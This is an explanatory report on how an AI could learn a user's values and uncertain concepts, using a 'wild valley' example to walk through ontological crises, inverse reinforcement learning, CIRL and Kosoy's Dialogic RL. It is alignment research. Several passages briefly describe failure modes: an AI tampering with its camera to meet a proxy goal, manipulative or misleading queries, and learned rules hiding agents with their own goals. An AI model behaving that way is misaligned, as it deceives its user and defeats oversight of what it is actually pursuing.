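# Learning a user's values through dialogue when the user's own concepts are uncertain

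## Why an AI must learn a user's concepts as well as their preferences

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that studies how an AI system can find out what a person wants and act on it. In this report, that person is called the user. Most work in the area treats the user's preferences as the unknown, but an AI that serves a preference for health, fairness or wilderness must also learn which states of the world the user means by those words. Users are often unsure of this themselves. Preference elicitation (finding out what someone wants by asking them questions or showing them choices) then has to address what the user's words mean as well as how strongly the user wants something. One proposal for doing this is Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL), a scheme by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI learns its user's beliefs and preferences by asking questions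 and acts on what it learns.

Researchers disagree about what it means to align an AI with someone's values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of alignment were diverse and often shallow. Some of the papers treat alignment as matching two objective functions, the human's and the machine's. McKinlay and colleagues prefer to define it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, in which abstract values have to be expressed in many different contexts. Much of the difficulty comes from the values being abstract.

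### A valley that should stay wild

Suppose a user asks an AI to keep a valley "wild" but is unsure whether that means untouched by people or full of native species. In many valleys the two meanings would never conflict. They do once invasive plants start to crowd out the native ones, and only weeding, spraying or felling would bring the native ones back.

American law contains the same ambiguity. In the Wilderness Act of 1964, Congress described wilderness both as land "untrammeled by man" and as land managed to preserve its natural conditions. Landres, Brunson and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalness and Wildness*, call these two ideas wildness and naturalness, and describe places where managers can increase one only by reducing the other. In the Bandelier Wilderness in New Mexico, livestock had destroyed the ground cover, trees had moved in, and erosion was expected to strip most of the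 soil from the affected woodland within 100 to 200 years. In field research there and nearby, thinning the trees increased ground cover two- to sevenfold. But thinning would require chain saws and leave visible signs of people for about two decades.

Four terms help to state the AI's problem exactly. An **ontology** is the set of things, properties and possible events in terms of which someone describes the world. The user's ontology of the valley contains meadows, streams, native flowers and trespassing bulldozers. A **reward function** is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes according to how good they are for the user. Each meaning of "wild" gives a different one, as in this table of invented numbers:

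| What the AI does | Reward if "wild" means untouched | Reward if "wild" means full of native species |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valley alone | 10 | 2 |
| Removes the invasive plants | 0 | 10 |

A **prior** is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to its hypotheses before it has evidence. If the AI gives "untouched" a probability of 0.6 and "native species" 0.4, leaving the valley alone has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and removing the plants has 4. An AI that cannot ask will therefore leave the valley alone. **Regret** is the value a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. If the user meant native species, the AI earns 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. If the user meant untouched, the regret is zero. The expected regret is therefore 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. A question can be worth at most that much here, because an AI that learned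 the user's meaning before acting would earn 10 either way.

The table is usable only once somebody has written down its two columns. Three problems can prevent this, and they need different remedies.

*The AI does not know what the user's word refers to.* Here the user has a firm meaning in mind, but the AI's ontology may consist of satellite readings, soil moisture and plant counts, with nothing that corresponds to "wild". The AI has to translate the user's word into its own terms, which can require fine distinctions. The Rewilding Institute's *Wildness* defines wildness as freedom from human intent and naturalness as freedom from human effect. A stream altered by acid rain is free of human intent, since nobody set out to change it, but not of human effect. "Untouched by people" could mean either, and a user with firm views may never have had a reason to say which.

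Sometimes the user does not know what a concept means either, so the AI has no settled meaning to translate. Even experts may not have one. Boerigter, Parks and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the letter regarding "Guardians and gardeners"*, are still disputing with Landres and others whether the untrammeled quality of a wilderness deserves special status. They point out that the Wilderness Act never specifies what "wilderness character" is, and they accuse their opponents of having given different answers in different years. The USDA Forest Service's *Does wilderness have a role in 21st century conservation?* reports an analysis that rejects the choice between untrammeled and natural land. On this analysis, untrammeled land matters for its free ecological processes, natural land matters for what those processes produce, and both depend on the ecosystem's autonomy. If that is right, an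 AI that asks the user to choose between untouched land and native species is offering a poor set of options. Someone must still decide what to do about weeds, though, and the same article concedes that managers face trade-offs whenever they consider intervening.

Conversation can change the user's concept as well as reveal it. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) gives an invented example of a user who opposes abortion because all humans have a right to life. The AI asks about the death penalty, which the user supports, and then points out the contradiction. The user narrows the principle to humans who have not taken another's life. The example isn't evidence of how often dialogue has this effect, but it shows why an AI would be wrong to treat the user's first answer as a measurement of a fixed preference.

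*New knowledge shows that the concept does not fit the world.* Suppose the user settles on "untouched", meaning the valley as it was before people changed it, but it turns out that people had burned and planted there for centuries. Boerigter and colleagues note that US federal wilderness areas are ancestral homelands of Indigenous peoples, and that human stewardship shaped some of them. In such a case the user's instruction is clear, and the AI may have understood it correctly, but no state of the valley matches it.

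### Ontological crises

An AI's concepts can fail to fit the world even when no user is involved, because the AI's scientific understanding can improve. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal, which its programmers stated in terms of the old model, may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In that model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, it cannot evaluate its goal, because atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and the new model may not refer to them at all.

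Defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings remain defined when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the environment, and the readings are only a proxy for those effects. An AI whose goal was to get a certain kind of camera image of the valley could achieve it by tampering with the camera.

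His own proposal is to map the new model onto the old one. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function, which assigns a number to each state in O₀. Let φ be a function that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states. The composition U ∘ φ then assigns a number to each state of O₁, so the agent evaluates a new state by the old state or states it corresponds to.

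The result then depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc requires that φ depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and that it be nearly one-to-one when the two structures are nearly the same. He looks for φ together with a translation in the other direction. To test the pair, he translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. He runs the same comparison from old to new, and also checks that the translated states predict the same sensor readings. A search program then adjusts both translations to reduce the total mismatch as far as it can.

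De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched left end to left end and right end to right end, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner ones. Under U ∘ φ, the right end has utility 1 and every other place has utility 0, which is what most people would expect.

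The example favors the method because the goal sits at a landmark that the agent can see in both models. Had the goal been the third of the four old places, the same φ would have given the new third place a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth place a utility of 1. The agent could not determine from the two models whether the programmer would have wanted this. Similarly, the nearest counterpart of "before people touched it" might be the valley before the cattle came or the valley with the old burning resumed. The choice depends on what the user valued in the idea of an untouched place, which the agent cannot learn from predictive structure. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and fixed sensors and actions, and it becomes intractable when the models are large. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture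 of the world changes.

Crises of this kind may differ only in degree from everyday stretching of a concept. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong places both on a continuum, from trivial questions, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to changes of ontology where it is not clear what to do. A new footpath in the valley would fall near the easy end and the discovery of ancient burning near the hard one. If Miles is right in *Robert Miles's Shortform* (2022) that learning concepts which extend to new cases requires human values, an AI cannot finish learning a user's concepts before it starts learning their preferences.

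### What behaviour leaves open

An AI might try to learn a user's values by watching what the user does instead of through dialogue. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they act optimally, or optimally apart from random noise.

The AI might watch for years without seeing the user pull up a weed in the valley. The user may want the valley untouched, or may want native species but put the work off or be unable to tell a native plant from an invader. The behaviour is the same in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general and that more observation does not solve it. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a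 reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Even if the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because for any R one can choose the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an AI adopts, the policy would have at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function the AI cannot rule out.

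The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and find that it favours the wrong explanations. Three absurd ones are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The user cares about nothing and just happens to follow π.
- The user's reward consists in doing exactly what π prescribes, and the user pursues it perfectly.
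- The user's reward consists in avoiding what π prescribes, and the user always picks the worst available action.

Worse, for any sensible pair (p, R) there is a pair (−p, −R) that reverses both the planning and the goals and takes only a few extra symbols to write. Simplicity alone therefore barely distinguishes a user who wants the valley protected from one who wants it ruined and consistently fails to ruin it. A realistic account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases, so it is probably long. This last claim is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity assume a programming language that was not designed to favour one answer.

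People infer each other's wishes from behaviour and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI also needs some assumptions of this kind to infer a user's wishes.

Dialogue does not get around the theorem, because answering a question is also behaviour. A dialogue-based method makes the normative assumption that users' replies are evidence of what they think. This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Their model also assumes that the person and the observer describe the environment with the same set of states,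 so a mismatch of concepts between user and AI would add to the difficulties they prove.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Watching has another drawback, which is that people who are getting on with a task are not trying to be informative. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of coffee. Making a cup efficiently while a robot looks on is a poor way to teach the robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. (They add that the robot should not end up wanting coffee itself. Its fixed objective should be the human's reward, about which it gradually learns.)

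Their formal proposal, usually shortened to CIRL, is a game between a human and a robot. The reward function contains a parameter θ, drawn at the start from a set Θ of possible values. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the prior over Θ. On every turn, both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither teaching nor learning has to be programmed as a separate goal.

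In one worked example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes a larger batch. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below a half, takes the average of the remaining range, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the reward on that turn falls by 0.02 to 1, but the robot learns that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, about 4 more than the 90 staples.

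Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. Across 500 randomly sampled reward settings, demonstrations designed to teach led to less regret than demonstrations that only collected reward. An algorithm produced the demonstrations in place of a human, so the simulations measure what good teaching could achieve but not whether real users teach well.

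CIRL thus brings communication into value learning, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues read it as a programme of learning by observation, query and instruction. It fits the case where the user knows what "wild" refers to and the AI does not. If θ is the weight the user gives to native species and 1 − θ is the weight given to the absence of people, the AI can learn θ from what the user does and says. But somebody has to supply the set Θ, and with it the two features that θ weighs against each other. The user also has to know θ from the start, and a user who is undecided about the meaning of "wild" does not. A discovery about the valley's history could also show that one of the features was ill-defined.

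Later work on the framework kept this feature. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the requirement that the human act rationally and made much larger problems solvable. It did both by using the fact that the human in the game has full information. A human who acts imperfectly on a known reward differs from one who does not yet know the reward. The framework has still been influential, and McKinlay and colleagues think it is probably the origin of the view that alignment means coordinating objective functions.

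### Narrowing a concept with questions

Questions work best when the AI already has a list of candidate meanings. In a toy example from an online forum, an AI has four hypotheses about what its programmer cares about: cancer is good, cancer is bad, quality-adjusted life years are good, or quality-adjusted life years are bad. (A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.) The AI asks whether removing a tumour is good. The programmer says yes, which rules out two hypotheses and leaves "cancer is bad" and "quality-adjusted life years are good". These two give the same answer in most medical cases, so the AI asks about a case where they differ: whether killing everyone is good. Killing everyone would end cancer, but it would also end all life years. The programmer says no, which leaves only the hypothesis that quality-adjusted life years are good.

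Computer scientists call this active learning. If every question halves the list of remaining hypotheses, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so about twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one hypothesis from a million. Occasional wrong answers do not raise the number by much. Some lists, however, cannot be halved this way. Suppose the right hypothesis is "native species everywhere in the valley", and the list also contains, for each of a thousand meadows, "native species everywhere except in this meadow". A question about one meadow then eliminates only one wrong hypothesis, so the AI has to ask about all thousand.

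A more serious failure occurs when the right concept is not on the list. Suppose the programmer in the forum example cares about patients' consent as well as their health. The programmer would still have given the same two answers, and the AI would have been left with one hypothesis and complete confidence in it. It would then accept treating patients by force whenever that added healthy years. A question about forced treatment would have ruled out the last hypothesis, and the empty list would at least have been a warning sign, but an AI with only one hypothesis left has no reason to ask another question. Assigning probabilities to the hypotheses does not help either, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

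The same thing can happen in the valley. The AI's list contains "no human effects" and "full of native species", but the user, on reflection, cares about freedom from human intent. The AI asks whether to spray the invasive plants. The user says no, and the AI concludes that "wild" means no human effects. It then closes the valley to walkers because their boots wear paths into the meadows. The user doesn't mind paths that nobody planned, and would probably think the closure is the kind of management that makes a valley less wild.

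Even with a complete list, the wording of the questions remains a problem. The answer to "Is killing everyone good?" distinguishes between the hypotheses only if the AI and the programmer mean the same thing by "killing". An AI that is still learning what "wild" refers to may be no more certain about the other words in its questions.

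## The dialogue as a game of questions and actions

Dialogic RL addresses the problem of wording by giving every question both a formula, whose meaning never changes, and an explanation in ordinary language, which the user can reject. Kosoy described the scheme in a thread of research notes that she opened in October 2019. She called the description preliminary, and it presents the design in prose, without an algorithm or a proof.

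### Serving the user's own state of knowledge

Kosoy starts by defining success in Dialogic RL with what she calls a subjective regret bound, which limits how much worse the AI does than a comparison agent. That agent starts out with everything the user knows and believes, including what the user knows about their own values. The AI succeeds if it does as well as that agent would in the long run, as measured by expected utility, with probabilities taken from the user's beliefs.

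A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the long run matters. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value if γ is 0.9 and 99 per cent if γ is 0.999. Kosoy requires success only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where asking any fixed number of opening questions loses almost none of the total reward.

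Under this definition, the AI has to learn the user's doubts as well as the user's wishes. In CIRL, the human has no such doubts. A user in Dialogic RL may think it 60 per cent likely that "wild" means untouched, and the AI has to learn that probability too.

Kosoy relies on dialogue because she views the user as a "linguistic agent". She compares such agents to the nodes of a distributed AI system in which each node has its own objectives. She finds it plausible that only agents with language have well-defined values, or at least values definite enough to extend to situations they would never have reached on their own. She presents this as an open philosophical question, but if it is true, it would be a reason to prefer questions to observation even if observation were easy.

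### Formulas with explanations attached

The AI asks its questions in a formal language, F, which describes a model of the world as the AI sees it. The model contains observations, actions, rewards and what Kosoy calls corruption, meaning any process that manipulates the user or makes the user's answers unreliable. She leaves the kind of reward open. It could be a function of what the AI perceives, which would bring back the problem of the AI that tampers with its camera, but she also allows values that change over time and uncertainty to which the user cannot assign probabilities. The model also includes the conversation itself, so the AI can reason about how the user will respond to a question before asking it.

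In a typical query, the AI asks for the probability of some statement in F or the expected value of some quantity, so a user who is unsure of a concept can still give a useful answer. Suppose the rewards for leaving the valley alone are 10 and 2, as in the first table about the valley. A user who gives "untouched" a probability of 0.6 should report an expected reward of 6.8, and does not have to settle on a meaning first. A user who is certain that the reward is 6.8 would give the same answer. The AI can tell the two apart by asking for the probability that the reward exceeds 5. The first user should answer 0.6 and the second 1.

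Few people could read such a query in its original form. A formula about the valley might refer to thousands of plant counts and to which species were present before a certain date. Kosoy therefore has the AI attach a natural-language annotation to every query. The annotation should explain the formula and give the user reason to believe the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, then answers the query if the annotation is correct and they are able to answer.

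Explaining every formula from scratch would take too long, so Kosoy envisages the AI and the user building up a shared language. The AI defines a few concepts in F and explains them, and once the user has accepted them, both can use them to define more complex ones. In the valley example, the AI might begin with "native plant", go on to "meadow where native plants are spreading", and only then ask about a valley that is recovering. It may also define a concept by showing the user examples of meadows that do and don't count. The AI then has to find a rule that generalizes from the examples, and Kosoy wants it to choose from a fairly restricted set that excludes rules complex enough to contain agents. An agent within a rule could match the user's concept on every example while pursuing its own goal, then depart from the concept later.

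The weak point is that the user has to judge whether an annotation fits a formula they cannot read. Suppose the formula counts only deliberate interference with the valley, and the annotation reads "free of human influence". A user thinking of acid rain accepts the annotation and gives a number, which the AI then treats as an answer about deliberate interference. Building on earlier concepts helps only if the user understood those correctly, and the first concepts have nothing to build on. Kosoy sees strong connections between designing annotations and research on transparency, which tries to make the inner workings of AI systems understandable to people.

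### Manipulative questions and misleading explanations

Even an accurately annotated question can do harm, because reading it can change what the user thinks. An AI that searches all possible questions for the one with the best result may find one that works by manipulating the user. Kosoy proposes limiting the search through quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best-rated fraction of ordinary options instead of always taking the best one.

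Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary question in a million is manipulative and one in a hundred is useful. An AI that picks at random from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of asking a manipulative question, even if every manipulative question is in that 1 per cent. If it picked from the top hundred-thousandth, the risk could be as high as one in ten. Quantilization therefore works only if useful questions are much easier to find than manipulative ones, which Kosoy states as her key assumption. The risk also accumulates with each question, so at one in 10,000 per question, a conversation of a thousand questions has a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Kosoy expects the AI to learn over time how corruption works and to steer further away from it.

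For misleading annotations, she uses debate, in which a person hears arguments for and against a claim before judging it. The AI that wrote the annotation also writes a text that tries to refute it. In the acid rain case, the refutation could point out that the formula ignores pollution, and the user would then reject the annotation. The AI does not need to predict which text will convince the user. But the method assumes that the AI can find and explain the flaw, and that the user will recognize a good objection.

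Kosoy suggests a possible justification for debate in terms of probability, though she has not worked it out. Each argument is a piece of evidence, so a one-sided case resembles a selective report. If an AI knows ten arguments about an annotation, five on each side, and mentions only the favourable five, a user who takes them for a fair sample will become far too confident. A user who suspects the selection can discount what the AI says, but then learns little from it. The user avoids both problems by hearing the other five arguments as well.

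Debate also makes it harder to guarantee that the AI has low dangerousness, which is another of her aims. Dangerousness is her measure of how much worse things go if the AI runs than if it follows a safe default. In the discussion under her notes, she concedes that such a guarantee looks infeasible if Dialogic RL needs debate. Although an AI can become certain how a user would answer a query, in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change the answer, because that would mean ruling out every possible argument.

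The AI can also do harm through its physical actions, so at first it follows a baseline policy, which might be to do nothing or to imitate a human. It departs from this policy only as it learns from its questions and observations that doing so is safe. Kosoy notes that an effective AI would also have to find the best balance between asking questions and exploring on its own.

### Users who cannot give a straight answer

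Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence. Users may refuse to answer, contradict themselves, or change their minds. If they change their minds, the AI uses the later answer. If their answers conflict, the AI explains the contradiction and asks them to resolve it, much as in the example of the user who opposed abortion and supported the death penalty.

Refusals affect the definition of success. If the user cannot say anything about a meadow's worth, the AI cannot be expected to match an agent that knows the user's full state of mind. Kosoy suggests either assuming that the questions the user can answer are enough, or lowering the standard and comparing the AI with an agent that knows every answer the user could have given. Under the lower standard, the AI could meet its regret bound with a user who answered almost nothing, so meeting the bound would be little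 evidence that the user was well served.

The AI must make some decisions before the user has finished thinking. Kosoy proposes that it ask for a committed answer only shortly before doing something irreversible that depends on the answer. Before felling trees in the valley, for instance, it would show the user the best trade-offs that each possible answer would leave open. The user may still change the answer afterwards. The AI cannot bring the trees back, but it should do the best it can from then on. The AI need not ask if it can reliably predict the answer.

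In a variant of the scheme, Kosoy adds a safeguard in case the design is mistaken. The AI's prior includes a small probability that all its assumptions are wrong and that it should shut down at once. Under this prior, the user also understands the formal question "Is this the case?" perfectly, without an annotation. If the AI thinks it likely enough that the user, if uncorrupted, would say yes at some point in the future, it shuts down immediately. Kosoy admits that this does not help if the user would say yes only after a catastrophe.

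One commenter objected that the design has many parts and wanted a proof that it solves some simpler formal problem. Kosoy replied that she was not sure such a reduction exists. She argued that most of the parts correspond to assumptions about users. The design includes debate and quantilization because people can be manipulated, and committed answers because people have limited access to their own knowledge and values. It needs translation between languages because nobody has a formal account of how people communicate. The exception is the baseline policy, which reflects the assumption that the AI's surroundings are not entirely secure. Kosoy explained why she included each part but did not show that the parts work together, and they may not, given the conflict between debate and low dangerousness.

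### A simplified game

Kosoy later described a much smaller problem as a starting point for mathematical work on Dialogic RL. She posted it in answer to a forum question, *What's a decomposable alignment topic*, whose author wanted topics on which a small group could make conceptual progress once somebody had divided up the task. Her problem is a game with seven ingredients:

| Ingredient | Symbol | Example from the valley |
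|---|---|---|
| Actions | A | Leave the valley alone; restock it with native species |
| Queries | Q | "How probable is it that 'wild' means untouched?" |
| Annotations | N | A paragraph about the word "untouched"; a set of photographs |
| Worlds | W | One full account of what each action is worth and what happens after each annotated query |
| Fixed meaning of the queries | σ | A rule that gives each query a number in each world |
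| Hypotheses about the user's beliefs | H | "75 per cent sure of untouched"; "25 per cent sure of untouched" |
| The AI's prior over the hypotheses | ζ | One half each |

The set of worlds is W = [0,1]^A × {g, b, u}^(Q×N). A world assigns each action a reward between 0 and 1 and labels each pair of a query and an annotation as good (g), bad (b) or ugly (u). The user answers the AI's good queries but not its bad ones. Ugly queries represent every way a question could lead to disaster, and making one ends the game with a reward of zero.

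A hypothesis h is a probability distribution over worlds, and one hypothesis, h\*, describes what the user actually believes. The AI doesn't know h\* and has only a prior ζ over hypotheses. The game therefore has two layers of uncertainty: the user is unsure which world is real, and the AI is unsure what the user believes about it. Doubt about the meaning of "wild" belongs to the user's layer, because the user gives some probability to worlds where leaving the valley alone has a high reward and some to worlds where it has a low one.

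On each round, the AI either takes an action, which earns the reward and ends the game, or makes an annotated query. A good query q returns E_h\*[σ(q)], the average of the query's value σ(q) over all worlds, weighted by the user's probabilities. For the query in the table, σ(q) is 1 in worlds where "wild" means untouched and 0 in the others, so the average is the probability the user gives to "untouched".

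The goal is to use few queries and still earn close to the best expected reward an agent could earn if it knew h\*. For a given h\*, the AI's reward and the informed agent's reward are both expectations under the user's beliefs. The AI's performance is then averaged over the hypotheses according to ζ.

In the game, the label depends on both the query and the annotation, but the number depends only on the query. A better annotation can therefore make a query answerable, or keep it from ending the game, without changing what the query means. A misleading annotation can leave the query unanswered or end the game, but it can't produce a wrong number. The game therefore can't represent the user who misread "free of human influence" and confidently answered the wrong question, unless the modeller counts every such misunderstanding as ugly.

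Because a world includes the labels, the AI can also ask whether its questions are safe. For example, a query may mean "How probable is it that asking about the burning of the valley would be ruinous?", and the AI could ask this before it raises the subject. But the AI's success in the game depends on the user's estimate of the risk, so it can still do very well if it asks a dangerous question that the user wrongly thinks is harmless.

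In Kosoy's game, the user's beliefs never change, the answers are exact, and the AI takes only one action, so it can't learn by trying things. The game also assumes that somebody has already translated the user's concepts into the AI's terms, because σ is part of the set-up. The worlds contain no meadows or plants, and the word "wild" affects only the rewards. The remaining problem is to choose which questions to ask, how to explain them, and when to stop asking and act.

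### Whether to ask about the valley

Suppose leaving the valley alone is worth 0.9 if "wild" means untouched and 0.1 if "wild" means full of native species. Restocking it is worth 0.1 under the first meaning and 0.9 under the second. The user is either 75 per cent or 25 per cent sure that "wild" means untouched, and the AI thinks these two cases are equally likely.

If the user thinks "untouched" is 75 per cent probable, leaving the valley alone has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and restocking has 0.3. If the user thinks it is 25 per cent probable, the two rewards are swapped. An AI that acts without asking can expect 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half, whichever action it picks, for an average of 0.5. If it first asks the user how probable "untouched" is, it learns from the answer which action the user favours and can expect 0.7.

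If a query leads to disaster with probability p, asking is worth (1 − p) × 0.7 on average. This is more than the 0.5 from acting without asking only if p is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The threshold is this high because a disaster in this game is worth 0, only 0.5 less than acting without asking. If disasters were worth −100 on the same scale, the AI should accept a risk of no more than about 0.2 per cent.

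The query may also go unanswered, with probability b. Suppose the AI learns nothing from the silence and then acts blind. Asking yields 0.7 × (1 − p − b) + 0.5 × b, which is better than acting blind immediately if p is below (2/7) × (1 − b). If the user can't answer the query half the time, the AI should accept only half the risk, 1/7 instead of 2/7.

This gives a way to compare annotations. Suppose a short annotation carries no risk of ruin but leaves the user unable to answer half the time, while a long, persuasive one fails 10 per cent of the time and carries a 5 per cent risk of ruin. The AI's expected value is 0.6 with the short annotation and 0.645 with the long one. If the two succeed or fail independently, the AI does better still, at about 0.67, by trying the short annotation first and using the long one only if the user can't answer. That plan takes one and a half queries on average.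 The AI therefore has to weigh the number of queries against the risk, because minimising queries alone would lead it to choose the more dangerous plan.

Some queries would be useless here, even if they were safe. If the AI asks for the average of the two rewards, which is roughly what the valley is worth to someone who picks an action by tossing a coin, either user will answer 0.5. Other queries would be informative but unnecessary. If the AI knew that the user was either 75 or 60 per cent sure of "untouched", leaving the valley alone would be best in both cases, so it could act without asking which.

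### What a proof would have to assume

Kosoy posted the game as an open problem and proved no bounds for it. She asked for sets of assumptions that lead to non-trivial results, both positive and negative ("no algorithm can achieve a bound better than..."). Nobody appears to have published such results since. But a few simple cases follow directly from the rules, and they show which assumptions matter.

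The problem is easiest when the AI can safely ask for the expected reward of every action and always gets an answer. It asks about each action once and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Even if its prior is badly wrong, it chooses as well as an agent that knew h\* from the start. But there can be too many actions to ask about. An action here stands for everything the AI will do, so a plan with thirty yes-or-no choices has more than a billion versions.

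The number of hypotheses can also limit the number of queries. If the AI can find a safe, answerable query that distinguishes any two hypotheses, each answer rules out at least one, so the AI never needs more queries than it has hypotheses. It may need far fewer. A single query about how probable "untouched" is would separate ninety-nine hypotheses, ranging from 1 per cent sure to 99 per cent sure. The user would have to report a probability to the nearest hundredth, which the game allows but few people could do.

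Ugly queries can make a good result impossible. Suppose the AI has only one useful query, with ten possible annotations, and doesn't know which one works. If the other nine get no answer, it can try them one after another and will succeed after five or six queries on average. If the other nine are ruinous, its first attempt yields 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on average, so it should act without asking and accept 0.5. An agent that knew the user's beliefs would get 0.7, and no algorithm without that knowledge can match it. Any positive result needs an assumption that rules this out. Kosoy's claim that useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones is an informal version of such an assumption.

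She recommends looking for the smallest version of the game about which one can still prove something, starting with bounds that depend on the sizes of the sets and refining them later. She mentions the VC dimension as a model for the refinement. This measure from learning theory describes how flexible a set of hypotheses is, and equals the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can sort into yes and no in every possible way. Suppose a user thinks the valley stops being wild above some number of visitors a day. If the limit can be any number, there are infinitely many hypotheses, but the VC dimension is only 1, because no limit would count forty visitors as too many and fifty as acceptable. Learning theorists can use the VC dimension to bound the number of examples a learner needs even when the set of hypotheses is infinite, but Kosoy's game has no comparable measure yet.

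Kosoy did have proofs for an earlier family of schemes, in which the AI can hand over decisions to a human advisor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, she recalls a sublinear regret bound for a version in which only the advisor sees the reward. Sublinear regret means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero over time. The proof needed the strong assumption that the optimal action is always the one the advisor is most likely to choose. A user who leans towards the wrong meaning of "wild" would violate it. She then studied a setting in which the AI can see the reward, for which *More precise regret bound for DRL* gives a bound that is explicit up to a constant factor. This bound depends on the number of hypotheses, on how often the advisor acts optimally, and on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the environment takes to forget its starting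 point. A bound for the dialogue game would presumably need similar quantities, with the chance that a query is answerable replacing how often the advisor acts optimally.

### The doubt that remains after the answer

One answered query lets the AI learn the user's beliefs, which raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7. That is the best possible result by the game's standard, so the AI's regret is zero. But the user is still only 75 per cent sure of one meaning or the other. If somebody could improve those beliefs by establishing which meaning was right, the AI would pick the matching action and earn 0.9.

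The 0.7 is also the user's own estimate. If users who claim to be 75 per cent sure are right only 60 per cent of the time, following them yields 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, even though the AI has met all the game's requirements.

The full proposal can improve the user's beliefs somewhat through a second channel, where the user asks the AI questions in ordinary language. The AI translates each question into F and gives arguments for and against its translation, which the user then accepts or rejects. A user who is unsure about "wild" could ask what the valley would look like in fifty years under each plan. Kosoy warns that a detailed description of a possible future may contain material that manipulates or harms the reader. She suggests keeping the answers short, or shaping the AI's prior so that the AI recognizes and withholds such material.

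Kosoy also lets the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user could never carry out, so that the user's limited computing power does not limit the AI's understanding of the world. For example, the user might believe that restocking is right if a certain model of plant growth shows the native species spreading without help. The user can't run the model, but the AI may be able to. It would then act on both the user's belief and the result, and could do better than the user would have alone.

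Both methods work best when the doubt is about facts. If the user is unsure of "untouched" only because nobody knows whether people ever farmed the valley, a soil sample might settle it, and the AI could reach 0.9. But no sample would settle the question for a user who knows the valley's whole history and still can't decide what "wild" means. The game represents both users in the same way, by a distribution over worlds in which the actions have different rewards. This assumes that one of the meanings is already right, even for the undecided user. If neither is, nobody can reach 0.9, and the user's "75 per cent" has to mean something other than the probability of being right.

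## What the user believes about the AI's own choices

When the AI asks what restocking the valley would be worth, the user has to imagine the AI restocking it. Dialogic RL therefore assumes that the user has beliefs about the world as the AI sees it, including what would happen if the AI did things it may never do. Kosoy asks what these counterfactuals mean from the user's point of view. The AI sees itself as choosing its actions, while the user sees themselves as choosing the AI's program and sees the AI's actions as part of what happens afterwards.

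### A neighbour who reads the program

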